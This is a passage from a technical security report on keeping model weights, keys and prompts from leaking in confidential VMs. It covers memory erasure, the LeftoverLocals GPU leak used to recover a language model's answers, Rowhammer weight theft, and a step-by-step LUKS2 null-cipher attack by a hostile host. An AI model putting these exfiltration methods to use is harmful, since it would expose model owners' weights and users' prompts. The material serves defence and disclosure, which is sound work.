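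The software is more than 20 years old, and encryption has since changed one part of the result. If a program receives a weight key over TLS, the kernel's network buffer holds only ciphertext. But a confidential pod may fetch the key from a local service, as Confidential Containers allows. If that connection is unencrypted, the kernel's buffer holds the key in plaintext, and the service may also keep a copy.

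### Moves in Rust, garbage collection in Java and Go

Rust programs often use RustCrypto's *zeroize*, a library that can erase a value automatically when the program is done with it and guarantees that the compiler won't remove the erasure. It doesn't clear copies left in registers, copies spilled from registers to the stack, or old buffers left behind when a list grows and moves to new memory.

Rust's moves cause another problem. These two lines create a key on the stack and then move it to the heap:

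```
let secret = Secret { key: fetch_key() };
let stored = Box::new(secret);
```

Moving a Rust value from `secret` to `stored` may copy its bytes. Rust then forbids the program to use `secret` again, so `zeroize` later erases only `stored`. Trail of Bits' *Memory zeroization* shows that the old bytes may remain on the stack.

The guide recommends stricter tools for more important secrets. Rust can prohibit moving a value, and the `secrecy` library makes programmers write `expose_secret` wherever they use the key. Neither prevents every copy. A program that creates a key before putting it into a `secrecy` container leaves a copy on the stack. For the strongest protection, the guide suggests using the secret in a separate process and then ending that process.

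Java and Go have garbage collectors, which reclaim memory that a program no longer uses. A Java program can't overwrite a `String`. It can overwrite an array of bytes, but the collector may already have moved the array and left a copy of the bytes at the old address.

Go has an experimental package for this problem, `runtime/secret`. According to Go's *secret* (2026), a programmer passes a function to `secret.Do`, which runs it and then clears the registers and stack it used. Go also clears the heap memory that the function allocated, but only after the garbage collector detects that the program no longer references it.

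`secret.Do` covers more than `zeroize` does, including the old buffers left behind when lists grow. It doesn't cover global variables, and it works only on Linux with common 64-bit Intel, AMD and Arm processors. On other systems it runs the function without erasing anything, so a program could lose the protection without any error message. In August 2026, developers still had to enable the package explicitly when building a program.

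If a model loader allocated memory for the decrypted weights inside the function, Go would treat all 140 GB as secret and clear them later. Go's documentation recommends copying results into memory that the caller has allocated.

### Eight copies in a Python loader

Programmers write most model-loading code in Python, where text strings and `bytes` objects are immutable, meaning that a program can't change them after creating them. It therefore can't overwrite them either. Suppose a loader receives its 32-byte key as base64 text inside a JSON document:

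```
body = response.read()           # {"key": "..."}
text = json.loads(body)["key"]
key = base64.b64decode(text)
cipher = AESGCM(key)
```

In CPython, the standard version of Python, these four lines typically produce the following copies:

| Step | Copy | Form of the key | Can the loader overwrite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response arrives | Kernel network buffer, or the TLS library's buffer | base64 | No |
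| `read` | Python's input buffer | base64 | No |
| `read` | `body` | base64 | No |
| `json.loads` | Temporary string with the whole document | base64 | No |
| `json.loads` | `text` | base64 | No |
| `b64decode` | Temporary `bytes` version of `text` | base64 | No |
| `b64decode` | `key` | 32 raw bytes | No |
| Cipher | Expanded AES key | Raw bytes, at the start | No, but the library may clear it |

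That makes eight copies, six in base64 and two in raw form. The exact number depends on the versions of Python and its libraries, and there may be more copies in registers and on the stack. Writing `del key` removes only the name. Python releases the memory once nothing else refers to the object, but the bytes stay there until something overwrites them.

If the service sent the key as 32 raw bytes, without JSON or base64, the loader could read them into a mutable `bytearray` and overwrite it after decrypting the weights. This would cut the number of copies to four. *Known security limitations*, from the widely used encryption library python-cryptography, confirms that many of the library's functions accept such mutable buffers. The library doesn't clear memory by default, because it can't clear `bytes`.

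### Clearing pages in the kernel

Linux clears a page of memory before giving it to another process, so one program can't normally read another's old keys. But the kernel usually clears the page only when reallocating it, so keys can remain in memory after a program releases the page. Until the page is cleared, a kernel flaw or a dump of the whole VM could expose them.

The boot option `init_on_free=1` makes the kernel clear memory, including its own buffers, as soon as it is released. According to the kernel's help text, in a copy published by AlmaLinux, the slowdown is 3 to 5% in most cases. Distributions such as Ubuntu and Debian chose `init_on_alloc`, which slows the system less and clears memory when a program or the kernel requests it (Cook, *init_on_alloc/init_on_free boot options*). In July 2025, Cook proposed that the kernel's recommended settings for hardened systems also clear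 memory on release (Cook, 2025, *configs/hardening*). The owner of a confidential VM can turn on `init_on_free` in the guest image without waiting for a distribution to do it.

The option alone wouldn't help the Python loader much, because Python keeps most released memory for reuse and doesn't return those pages to the kernel while the server is running.

Erasure would work much better with a separate process, as Trail of Bits suggests for Rust. A short-lived helper could fetch the key, decrypt the weights into memory that it shares with the inference server, and exit. The kernel would then clear the helper's private memory and any network buffers it had released. This should remove all eight copies without anyone having to find them, but any copy inside the local service that supplied the key would remain.

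### What FIPS 140-3 requires

FIPS 140-3, *Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (NIST, 2019), is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that performs encryption. It covers the management of keys and other sensitive values. *Tidying Up*, an engineering article, summarises the rules for zeroization, the erasure of these values. A module must overwrite secrets with zeros, ones or random data, treat the erased values as inaccessible, erase any checksums of the secrets, and indicate to the user when it has finished.

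These rules apply only to the module. If the Python loader uses a certified encryption library, the library must be able to erase its own copy of the key. The strings `body` and `text` are outside the module, so the owner can't tell from the certification whether they are still in memory.

### When erasing the key is worth the trouble

The maintainers of python-cryptography don't consider unerased memory a high risk for most users. They cite a secure-coding guideline that rates an attack as unlikely and a repair as expensive. Erasure also achieves little if a program needs its key all the time. A web server uses its private TLS key for every new connection, so a memory dump taken at almost any time will contain that key.

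A weight key is different because the server needs it only while loading the model. If loading takes five minutes and the server then runs for 30 days, the key is needed in memory for about 0.01% of that time. After a successful erasure, a dump from day three can still contain weights, but not the 32-byte key that decrypts every stored copy of the model. A small leak, such as a bug that discloses a few kilobytes of memory, would then expose only a tiny fraction of the weights.

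Erasing the key helps much less against an intruder in the guest, who may be able to request it again from the pod's local service. To prevent this, the owner would also have to block such requests once the model has loaded. A server that loads further models on demand should fetch each key again when it needs it, which also leaves a record at the broker.

The server can't erase the weights as it does the keys, because the copy on the GPU has to stay readable for as long as the server answers requests. It can often clear the copy in main memory once the weights are on the GPU. Clearing 140 GB at 10 GB per second takes about 14 seconds.

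## Data left in GPU memory: LeftoverLocals

When an inference server stops, the weights on the GPU and the fragments of data that calculations left elsewhere on the chip remain until something overwrites them. The next program on the same GPU may be able to read this data.

In January 2024, researchers at Trail of Bits showed that GPUs from several makers failed to clear one small type of memory between programs. They used the flaw, which they named LeftoverLocals, to recover a language model's answers, but not its weights.

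### Global and local memory

Besides global memory, which holds the weights, a GPU has local memory, a small, fast area inside each of its compute units, usually 16 to 64 KB in size. Threads working on the same piece of a calculation share it. (NVIDIA calls it "shared memory" and uses "local memory" for something else.)

An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, or about 5.5 MB in total.

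An inference server runs a long series of short GPU programs, for example one for each matrix multiplication. Such a program often divides the matrices into tiles. It copies a tile of weights and a tile of inputs into local memory, multiplies them and moves on to the next pair. The last tiles are still in local memory when the program ends.

### What the researchers tested

On the affected GPUs, nothing cleared local memory before the next program started. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) explains that to read the leftover data, an attacker only needed to run a GPU program on the same machine, without special privileges. The victim could be another user's program or one in a different Docker container. The attack left almost no traces, because GPUs don't log reads of uninitialised memory.

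To test a device, the researchers had one program fill local memory with a known number and another look for it. The paper version by Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, counts 11 devices in the text, but its tables list 14:

| GPU maker | Devices tested | What the second program found |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone 12 Pro, iPad Air (3rd generation), MacBook Air (M2) | The known number |
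| AMD | Radeon RX 7900 XT, RX 6700 XT, Ryzen 7 5700G | The known number |
| Qualcomm | Two Android phones | The known number |
| Arm | Two Google Pixel phones, a Samsung tablet | Other non-zero values, which Arm said were not a leak |
| Imagination | A Motorola phone | Only zeros, but Google found the flaw on other devices |
| NVIDIA | GeForce RTX 4070 | Only zeros |
| Intel | A NUC mini-computer | Only zeros |

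The NVIDIA result comes from one consumer card. The evidence for the data-centre GPUs that run most large models is NVIDIA's own statement that its devices were not affected.

The flaw's identifier is CVE-2023-4969, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) gives it a medium severity of 6.5 out of 10.

### How they recovered a model's answers

The researchers used the inference program llama.cpp to run an open 7-billion-parameter model on the RX 7900 XT. A second program on the same GPU repeatedly read the data left in local memory.

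A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the last step for each token, it multiplies a large matrix of weights, about 128 MB in this model, by a short list of numbers that summarises the text so far. The list is only about 4 KB, so it fits entirely in local memory. Anyone with both the list and the matrix can repeat the multiplication and learn which token the model chose.

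The attacker reads the list from local memory and takes the matrix from a public copy of the model, so the attacker must know which model the victim is using. Sorensen and Khlaaf argue that the weight fragments in local memory would be enough to identify it, if it is an open model that the attacker can download for comparison.

The recovered text was close to the original, but some tokens were missing or appeared twice, and others were replaced by similar words, such as "Facebook" in place of another name.

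The researchers made the attack easier by changing the victim's software. llama.cpp's code for this multiplication kept only partial results in local memory, so they replaced it with a version that stored the whole list. They believe a more complicated attack would work on the original code, but they didn't demonstrate one.

The same attack would not work against a secret model, because the attacker would have no public copy of the last matrix.

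### Could repeated reads add up to the weights?

Each read yielded up to 5.5 MB. The model has about 33 layers, which gives the widely quoted figure of 181 MB per query. Stored at 2 bytes per parameter, a model of this size takes up 14 GB, so 181 MB is about 1.3% of it. (The test used a compressed version of roughly 5 GB.)

Sorensen and Khlaaf estimate that about 80 MB of those 181 MB would be weights, at about 2.5 MB per layer, and the rest would be inputs. They calculated this from the sizes of the memories and matrices and didn't try to assemble a copy. They describe the last layer's weights as too large to steal completely.

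If every pass through the layers exposed a different 80 MB, 175 passes would cover all 14 GB. A server makes one pass for each token it writes, so a single answer of moderate length could be enough. Several things make this much harder in practice:

- The leftover tiles are probably much the same each time. A matrix multiplication usually works through the tiles in a similar order, and only the last ones remain. The GPU may distribute the work differently from run to run, which would expose some new tiles. Even if each pass left a random selection, a thief would need about 800 passes to see 99% of the weights.
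- Many passes may leave no weights at all. When a server writes one token at a time for one user, it uses each weight only once per pass, so there is little reason to copy the weights into local memory. Tiles of weights are more likely to appear while the server processes a long prompt or several users' requests together.
- The tiles have no labels. The thief would have to work out which layer each one came from and where it belongs, without a reference copy if the model is secret.
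- The thief's program has to run immediately after the right one of the victim's programs. The missing tokens in the researchers' test show that it sometimes didn't.

An attacker who can also send prompts to the model might overcome some of these obstacles, for instance by varying the prompt's length to change which tiles come last, but nobody appears to have tried. Stealing a complete secret model through local memory still looks unlikely, though not impossible.

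Fragments can still be useful. If a company built its secret model by training an open one further, the leftover weights might resemble the open model's weights closely enough to reveal which open model the company used.

If software decrypted the model on the GPU, the weight key would be easier to steal than the weights, because an expanded AES-256 key is 240 bytes and fits easily into the local memory of one compute unit. In the NVIDIA design, the guest decrypts the weights in main memory, so the weight key never reaches the GPU.

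### The makers' responses

Trail of Bits reported the flaw to CERT/CC in September 2023 and gave the makers 125 days to respond before publishing.

Apple replied only three days before publication, confirming fixes in its A17 and M3 chips. When the researchers tested again in January 2024, an older iPad seemed to have a fix too, but the M2 MacBook Air was still leaking. Qualcomm had released new firmware for some devices. Imagination had fixed its driver in version 23.3, which customers received in December 2023. Arm and NVIDIA said their GPUs were unaffected, and Intel didn't reply.

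AMD took longer. Its security bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops processes from running in parallel on the GPU and clears registers between them. Blocking parallel work makes sense because clearing registers between processes can't protect one that is still running, and CERT/CC warns that an attacker may also be able to read data from a GPU program while it is processing.

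The new mode is off until an administrator turns it on. AMD expects it to slow down machines where several processes would otherwise use the GPU at once, and more so as the number of processes grows. Clearing the registers adds a little to the slowdown. An inference server that has the GPU to itself should slow down very little.

The mode became available gradually:

| AMD product | Software with the new mode |
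|---|---|
| Instinct MI300X (data centre) | Host driver from May 2024 to separate virtual machines; ROCm 6.2.4 to separate processes |
| Instinct MI210 (data centre) | Host driver and firmware from June 2025 to separate virtual machines; ROCm 6.3.1 to separate processes |
| Instinct MI250 (data centre) | ROCm 6.3.1 to separate processes |
| Radeon RX 7000 and 9000 | Drivers from May and June 2025 |
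| Radeon RX 5000 and 6000 | Linux driver from May 2025; Windows driver planned for October 2025 |

A machine with all these updates still leaks if nobody has enabled the mode. Some systems may also lack the updates. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) listed the package containing AMD's firmware as vulnerable in all seven releases it covered, with the fix deferred.

Clearing the memory is also easy to get wrong. Mesa, an open-source graphics driver, already cleared local memory on AMD GPUs, but it used a separate GPU program to do so. An attacker's program could run between the victim's program and the clearing program, and the researchers found the leak on machines running Mesa. To prevent this, the GPU has to finish a program and clear its memory in one uninterruptible step.

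An application can also clear its own local memory at the end of each GPU program. The compiler may remove this step, as it does with erasures in main memory, and most of the code is in libraries that the application's developers didn't write.

### Global memory after a job ends

If the next program could read global memory, which holds the whole model, an attacker wouldn't have to piece the model together from the fragments in local memory.

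Older NVIDIA GPUs did leak global memory. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving, Compute- and Data-Intensive Computing using Heterogeneous Trusted Execution Environment* (2019) summarises a study by Maurice and colleagues, which found that four of five ways of cleaning up a GPU in a virtualised environment left sensitive data in global memory. The 2019 paper reports that NVIDIA improved protection from its Maxwell generation onwards, and the paper's own tests on a TITAN X support this. A full reset of that card took just under a second. Sorensen and Khlaaf suspect that this earlier research is one reason they found no leak on NVIDIA's hardware.

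Gu and colleagues studied the H100 and traced how NVIDIA's current driver clears global memory. When the driver frees pages, it instructs the GPU to fill them with zeros. Normally one of the GPU's copy engines does this. In confidential computing mode, the path to the GPU is untrusted, so the driver signs each instruction and sends it to a security processor on the chip. That processor checks the signature, clears the memory in chunks and reports when it has finished.

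The host can see these instructions but can't change them without invalidating the signature. The reports that come back have no such protection, and Gu and colleagues warn that the host could manipulate them. A false report might lead the driver to reuse memory too early, but their paper doesn't demonstrate an attack.

The driver clears only memory that a program has given back, and PyTorch keeps freed GPU memory in its own pool instead of giving it back. If a server unloads one model and loads another without restarting, parts of the first model may stay in that pool. Only code in the same process can normally read them, but a bug in the server might expose them.

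### Starting and ending confidential mode

NVIDIA resets the GPU between tenants, using the same reset that applies a change of mode. According to Nertney, a lock blocks all access to the GPU's memory until the firmware has cleared it. The firmware also clears the registers and small on-chip memories, which should include local memory, before the next user gets the GPU.

A reset is also necessary when a confidential VM ends and another takes over the GPU. NVIDIA (2025) explains in a guide for operators that the session keys disappear when the driver shuts down, and that the GPU can't start a new session until a reset clears it. A host that stops a VM abruptly therefore shouldn't be able to start its own session and read the old weights.

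The same guide tells operators to keep the driver loaded when no program is using the GPU, because a reset would otherwise interrupt their work. A confidential VM that runs many jobs over several months may therefore never reset its GPU. Between jobs, the weights disappear only because the driver clears the pages it frees. An owner who wants more certainty can start a new VM for each model.

NVIDIA's firmware clears the GPU's memory during a reset, so owners largely have to trust the company that this happens. They can run a basic test by filling the memory with a known pattern, resetting the GPU and searching for the pattern from a new VM.

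NVIDIA says that in confidential mode its RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell also encrypts the data it sends to its memory chips. If the key changes with every reset, any data left in the chips would be unreadable even if the clearing failed.

### Partitioned and virtual GPUs

Clearing GPU memory matters most when several customers use one GPU. Virtual GPU software lets a provider share a GPU between virtual machines, while NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the hardware into partitions, each with its own memory.

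Trail of Bits thought such systems would probably prevent LeftoverLocals because they keep customers from sharing local memory, but it had no conclusive evidence. But AMD's bulletin lists separate fixes to protect virtual machines from each other on the MI210 and MI300X, which suggests that a VM boundary alone wasn't always enough.

In NVIDIA's confidential mode, this question doesn't currently arise. Nertney's 2023 paper listed giving a VM part of an H100 as a planned use. But by late 2025 NVIDIA listed MIG as unsupported in this mode, along with a service that lets several processes run on the GPU at once. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes only modes in which a VM receives one or more whole GPUs.

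Anything that shares the GPU with the inference server, such as a second model or a monitoring tool, must therefore run in the same guest, and the owner has to trust it.

### Weights read from a running GPU

Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, have since stolen model weights from GPU memory by using Rowhammer rather than by reading leftover data. Rowhammer is a hardware fault in which rapid access to one row of memory flips bits in adjacent rows. By flipping the right bits, an ordinary user's program on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 gained access to all of the GPU's memory. It could then read a language model's weights and secret keys that one of NVIDIA's cryptographic libraries was using.

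Clearing memory doesn't prevent this attack, because the attacker reads the data while it is still in use. The attack works only if error correction is off, which was the default on two cloud providers' A6000 and A4000 machines. The researchers targeted workstation cards and knew of no such attack on the type of memory in most server GPUs.

### Prompts left behind by inference servers

Inference servers also leave data behind in main memory. In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) studied llama.cpp and desktop programs for running models. Their experiments concerned users' prompts, not weights or keys.

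The researchers put a unique random marker in each prompt and searched the server's memory after it answered. A single request left 13 or 14 readable copies of its prompt. After twelve users had taken turns on the same server, the researchers could recover 110 copies of prompts, which came from eleven of the users.

The copies came from ordinary text handling, as did the copies of the key in the Python loader. The server decoded the request, inserted the prompt into a template and moved the text to larger buffers as the text grew. This work happens on the CPU even if the model runs on a GPU.

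The researchers then changed the server to clear several of these buffers and the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every token. The number of copies fell to 78 and the amount of recovered text fell by 69%, but the researchers could still recover prompts from the same number of users. Clearing the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%, so the time needed to clear copies was a much smaller problem than finding them all.

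Servers also keep some prompt data on purpose. llama.cpp can save the state of a conversation and restore it later, but it didn't check who owned the saved state. In all 200 trials, one logged-in user could restore another's conversation.

Many servers also reuse the KV cache when two prompts begin with the same text, which makes the second response faster. Ibrahim and colleagues could tell from the response time whether the server had already processed a particular beginning, even over a real long-distance connection. A user could therefore test guesses about what others had asked. Clearing the cache after every request would stop this, but the server would have to process the shared text again each time.

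## Swap and encrypted disks that store plaintext: the LUKS2 flaws

Clearing memory doesn't help if the operating system has already copied its contents to disk. Linux does this automatically, and the copies survive a restart. Confidential VMs encrypt their disks for this reason. But in October 2025, Trail of Bits disclosed that a hostile host could make eight confidential computing systems write their data to a disk that only looked encrypted.

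### Three routes from memory to disk

Linux manages memory in pages, usually 4 KB each. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Concepts overview*, the kernel frees pages differently depending on whether they hold file data or a program's own data, such as its heap and stack.

When a program writes to a file, the data first goes into the page cache, which keeps recently used file contents in memory. The kernel copies the data to the disk later, by default after about 30 seconds. If a loader writes a decrypted model to a temporary file and deletes it two minutes later, the model has very likely reached the disk. Deleting the file normally leaves the data there until something overwrites it.

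A program's own data isn't backed by a file, so the kernel moves it to swap when memory runs short. It tends to move pages that no program has used for a while, such as one holding a weight key that the server needed only at startup. If the program later erases the key from memory, the copy in swap can remain.

The kernel can also swap out files in tmpfs, a file system held in memory. Suppose a guest has 256 GB of memory. A loader decrypts a 140 GB model into tmpfs, and the inference server then reads it into its own 140 GB buffer. The two copies total 280 GB, so the kernel has to move at least 24 GB to swap, nearly all of it plaintext weights.

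The third route is hibernation. The kernel stops all activity, takes a snapshot of memory and writes it to persistent storage, as the Linux kernel documentation's *System Sleep States* explains. The snapshot is normally stored in swap space. Servers seldom hibernate, but a snapshot would contain the weight key and any weights in main memory.

### What memory locking prevents

A program can lock pages with `mlock`, which keeps them in RAM and out of swap. One locked page is enough to hold a key that decrypts model weights. The main exception is a suspend mode on laptops and some desktop computers that saves all of RAM to disk, including locked pages, according to Void Linux's *mlock(2)* manual page. Locking also doesn't keep a page out of a core dump.

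`mlock` also locks only the pages that the program specifies, so it would miss most of the eight copies in the Python loader. `mlockall` locks all of a process's memory, including the copies in Python's buffers, but the machine then needs enough RAM for everything else the process holds.

*memfd_secret(2)* describes a stricter alternative in Linux. Memory that a program obtains this way never goes to swap, and the machine can't hibernate while the program is using it. Even the kernel normally can't read this memory, so the program can't receive a key from the network straight into it. The program has to copy the key in from an ordinary buffer and then erase that buffer.

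### Swapping by the guest and by the host

When a guest swaps out a page, its kernel reads the plaintext and sends it to the disk through a shared buffer, like any other output. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a design for secure storage in confidential VMs, points out that these buffers are unencrypted, so the host can read the page unless the guest encrypts it first.

If the host tries to move a confidential VM's memory to the host's disk, it gets only ciphertext from the protected pages, as an administrator does when dumping a pod's memory from outside. Swapping by the guest, however, exposes the weights unless the guest's disk encryption works.

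### A disk header that the host can edit

Most Linux guests encrypt their disks with LUKS2, the current version of LUKS. A random volume key encrypts the data on the disk. A header at the start of the disk contains one or more keyslots, each holding a copy of the volume key encrypted under a passphrase. In a confidential VM, the guest usually gets the passphrase from a key broker or derives it from a workload secret.

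The header also names the ciphers used for each keyslot and for the data. Software has to read these names before it can decrypt anything, so LUKS2 stores them in plaintext, as *Linux disk encryption and self-encrypting drives* (2026) notes. The header has a checksum, but anyone who edits the header can recalculate it.

One of the ciphers that LUKS2 accepted was the null cipher, which ignores its key and returns the data unchanged. Developers use it for testing and as a temporary setting before they encrypt a disk properly. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* describes how a hostile host could misuse it:

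1. The host gives the guest a disk whose header names the null cipher.
2. The guest starts normally, passes attestation and obtains its passphrase.
3. It finds a LUKS2 header and assumes that it encrypted this disk itself before a restart.
4. The program that manages LUKS disks, cryptsetup, follows the header, and the volume opens without an error.
5. The guest takes this as proof that the disk is encrypted and starts writing to it. The host can read everything it writes.

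The header could specify the null cipher for the keyslot or for the data. If the keyslot used it, any passphrase opened the volume, so the host could prepare the disk without knowing any secret. The guest might then encrypt its data with a real cipher, but the host would have chosen the volume key.

If the header specified the null cipher for the data, the guest wrote plaintext to the disk. This version of the attack required a genuine header from a disk that the same guest had encrypted, which a cloud provider could copy from its own storage.

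Neither version decrypts data already on the disk. If the host changes only the cipher, the guest reads the old ciphertext as garbage. But the host can supply an empty file system instead, and a server with an empty cache may well refill it. The host can also put its own files on the disk, such as a configuration that turns on detailed logging. Trail of Bits mentions an older flaw, CVE-2021-4122, that did expose existing data. Before the fix, a manipulated header could make cryptsetup silently decrypt a whole disk.

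### The eight systems and their fixes

Trail of Bits listed eight affected systems and two CVE numbers:

| System | Identifier | Fixed version | How the fix checks the header |
|---|---|---|---|
| dstack | CVE-2025-59054 | 0.5.4 | Checks the settings |
| Edgeless Systems' Constellation | CVE-2025-58356 | 2.24.0 | Checks the settings |
| Edgeless Systems' Contrast | GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h | 1.12.1 in part, 1.13.0 | Checks a copy in guest memory |
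| Oasis Protocol's ROFL | None listed | oasis-sdk 0.7.2 | Checks the settings |
| Flashbots' tdx-init | None listed | 0.2.0 | Verifies a cryptographic tag |
| Fortanix Salmiac | None listed | No version listed | Verifies a cryptographic tag |
| Cosmian VM | None listed | No version listed | Checks the settings |
| Secret Network | None listed | No version listed | Checks the settings |

Confidential Containers had similar code, but its developers said nobody was using it in production yet.

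Severity scores range from medium to high. NVD's *CVE-2025-59054 Detail* gives 8.5 out of 10 for dstack, where the disk could expose the keys of an encrypted network tunnel. For Constellation, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) gives 8.3 and GitLab's *CVE-2025-58356* (2025) gives 6.0, because the two entries use different versions of the scoring system. GitLab's *GHSA-f5p4-p5q5-jv3h* (2025) gives 5.7 for Contrast. That score excludes tampering, since Contrast's guarantees had never included detecting changes to its volumes.

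Contrast fixed the flaw in two steps. Version 1.12.1 included cryptsetup 2.8.1, which rejects the null cipher in a keyslot unless the passphrase is empty but still allows it for the data. Corgea's copy of the advisory, *Contrast has insecure LUKS2 persistent storage partitions may be opened and used*, lists 1.13.0 as the first version to check the header. GitLab's entry lists 1.12.1 as fixed, so a scanner that relied on it would not have recommended the second update. Version 1.12.1 also had the logging fault that exposed the workload secret.

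Trail of Bits had no indication that anyone had exploited the flaws. This is only moderately reassuring, because a host could restore the original header after an attack and leave little evidence.

A hostile provider could also have learned of the problem before the disclosure on 30 October, because NVD published the dstack entry on 12 September. The months in Trail of Bits' timeline are very likely wrong. It dates the discovery to 8 October and cryptsetup 2.8.1 to 19 October, but the dstack advisory, *GHSA-jxq2-hpw3-m5wf*, dates the discovery to 7 August, and Fedora's *cryptsetup-2.8.1-1.fc43* (2025) shows that Fedora had packaged that version by 20 August.

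### Warnings from 2015 onwards

The trick was known by July 2015, when Qubes OS, an operating system built around isolated virtual machines, published a security bulletin about an "unusual LUKS header" that could defeat its protection against tampering. Cryptsetup's developers responded in version 1.6.8 by accepting only an empty passphrase with the null cipher. They added in the release notes that LUKS provides only confidentiality, and that a properly configured system needs separate protection against changes. Keyslots in the later LUKS2 format lacked the same restriction until cryptsetup 2.8.1.

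Before Intel released TDX, Wichelmann, Wilke and Eisenbarth at the University of Lübeck also warned about the header. They reported in *Unsigned header allows attacker to choose vulnerable AES implementation* that a host could edit it to select a slower software version of AES. The disk would still be properly encrypted, but the host could recover the volume key by observing the processor's cache.

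The maintainers of cryptsetup told Trail of Bits in 2025 that LUKS isn't meant to guarantee integrity in this setting and that older disks need the null cipher. Their position is reasonable for a laptop, whose owner mainly fears theft of the disk. A confidential VM gets its disk from the attacker every time it starts, so its developers have to add the missing check themselves.

### Why attestation still passes

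The guest's software is exactly what the owner approved, so the broker correctly releases the passphrase. As with WhatsApp's file of environment variables, the measurement normally doesn't cover the header, because the guest reads the header later from an external disk.

The correct passphrase doesn't prove anything about the disk. *SNPGuard* (2024), a design for starting SEV-SNP machines with an encrypted disk, has the owner send the disk key after attestation. The VM then treats a correct key as proof that the owner sent it. This works only if a wrong key can't open the disk, but a wrong key could open a LUKS2 volume with a null keyslot.

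### What the guest has to check before mounting

The guest should copy the header into its own protected memory, check the copy, and tell cryptsetup to use it instead of the header on the disk. Otherwise the host could show the guest a good header during the check and substitute a bad one before the volume opens. Trail of Bits describes three ways to check the copy.

The best defense against an edited LUKS2 header is a message authentication code (MAC), a tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The guest computes the header's tag when it first encrypts the disk and verifies it at each later start. The host can't produce a valid tag for an edited header, as long as the key comes from the broker or another source the host can't read.

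For existing disks without a tag, the guest can check each setting. Trail of Bits' example requires a specific AES cipher for both the keyslot and the data, exactly one keyslot, one data area and no unexpected options. Accepting only listed values is safer than searching for the null cipher, because a search would miss the Lübeck researchers' attack.

The guest can also add the header's settings to its attestation before it requests the disk key. The broker then withholds the key if the cipher is wrong. This puts the decision in one place, but the owner has to keep the broker's list of approved headers up to date.

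As with Meta's old images, whoever checks attestations also has to reject versions from before the fix, which Trail of Bits recommends.

A valid header doesn't protect the encrypted data from changes. *Practical Cryptographic Data Integrity Protection with Full Disk Encryption Extended Version* (2018) explains that ordinary disk encryption leaves no room for integrity tags because the ciphertext is the same size as the plaintext. LUKS2 can store the tags separately, but cryptsetup's *v2.8.0 ReleaseNotes* still called this authenticated encryption experimental.

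Even with integrity tags, a host can restore an old copy of the entire disk, because the old tags are still valid. This could bring back a configuration file that had debug logging turned on. Sommer and colleagues prevent this with counters that a trusted service keeps outside the host. Owners without such a service should keep security settings in the measured image.

Several recent projects make it easier to give a guest its disk key. Microsoft's *Extending confidential computing protection to your data disks* announced in November 2026 that Azure's confidential VMs can encrypt attached data disks themselves and obtain the key through attestation. The All Systems Go! conference talk *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* (2026) presented similar changes to systemd, which starts most Linux systems. Kuznetsov's *Self-encrypting VM images for confidential environments hands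 on* (2026) covers images that encrypt themselves. An owner using any of these should find out how the guest checks the header, since delivering a key safely doesn't ensure that the disk uses it.

### What a model server would have written

Whether a model server would have leaked its weights through such a disk depends on what it stored there:

| Data | Would it have reached the disk? | What the host would have gained |
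|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weight file | Often | Nothing new, since the weight key still protects the file |
| Weight key | If a program saved it in a file, or the kernel swapped it out | Every stored copy encrypted under that key |
| Plaintext weights | If the server cached a decrypted file there, or the kernel swapped them out | The model, or parts of it |
| Temporary files, logs and core dumps | If their directories were on this disk | Whatever they contained, possibly the key |
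| Swap | If the swap file was on this disk | Idle pages from any program in the guest |

A server that decrypted the model in memory, erased the key and had no swap would have exposed very little. The dstack case suggests that many servers aren't set up this way, because its guests saved network keys to the affected disk. A team that wants fast restarts could easily save a weight key there too.

Swap needs a separate check because it may be on its own partition. A guest could have a properly encrypted LUKS2 data disk and still swap to an unencrypted one.

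### Safer arrangements and what they cost in memory

The simplest protection against leaks through swap is to run the guest without it. This normally rules out hibernation too, because Linux has nowhere to store the snapshot. However, the guest then needs enough RAM for its peak demand. In the example with two copies of a 140 GB model, a guest with 256 GB would run out of memory, and the kernel would kill a program to free some, probably the inference server. Decrypting the model a few gigabytes at a time and copying each piece to the GPU would avoid most of this memory demand.

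A guest that needs swap can encrypt it with a random key that it generates at each boot and never stores, so old swap data becomes unreadable after a restart. If the guest uses dm-crypt, the kernel's disk encryption, without LUKS, the host has no header to edit. The host can still damage pages or replace them with older ones from the same session, which could crash the server or corrupt its data.

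A disk that must keep data between restarts needs LUKS2 with an authenticated header. The in-memory copy of the header takes about 16 MB by default, which hardly matters on a server this size.

The strictest arrangement has no writable disk. The guest starts from a read-only image and writes all its files to memory, including a 140 GB decrypted copy of the model if the software requires one. It can check the image with dm-verity, which compares each block with a tree of hashes whose root the guest already trusts. *SGX-LKL* (2019) describes this check for programs in SGX enclaves. Swap must also stay off, because it could move the files from memory to disk.

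Container images can take up many gigabytes, so Edgeless Systems' Contrast can store them on an encrypted, integrity-protected disk to save memory. The company says this is less secure than keeping them in RAM.

These protections also slow loading. In Sommer and colleagues' tests, a confidential VM read 6.56 GB per second from an unencrypted disk, 4.10 GB with LUKS and 2.53 GB with dm-verity. At those speeds, a 140 GB model takes about 21, 34 and 55 seconds to read, respectively. The weight file already has its own encryption, so the owner can avoid the slowdown by keeping it on an unencrypted read-only disk, provided that the file's encryption also detects changes.

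An ordinary Linux installation is a poor starting point for this because it writes logs, caches and temporary files in many places. The All Systems Go! talk *Running mutable OS images on Confidential VMs* (2026) describes moving such systems to confidential VMs as often closer to "security theater". For a server that only loads one model and answers requests, a read-only image without swap is usually practical, and the main expense is RAM.

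## Decrypted weight files and caches: from mobile apps to inference servers

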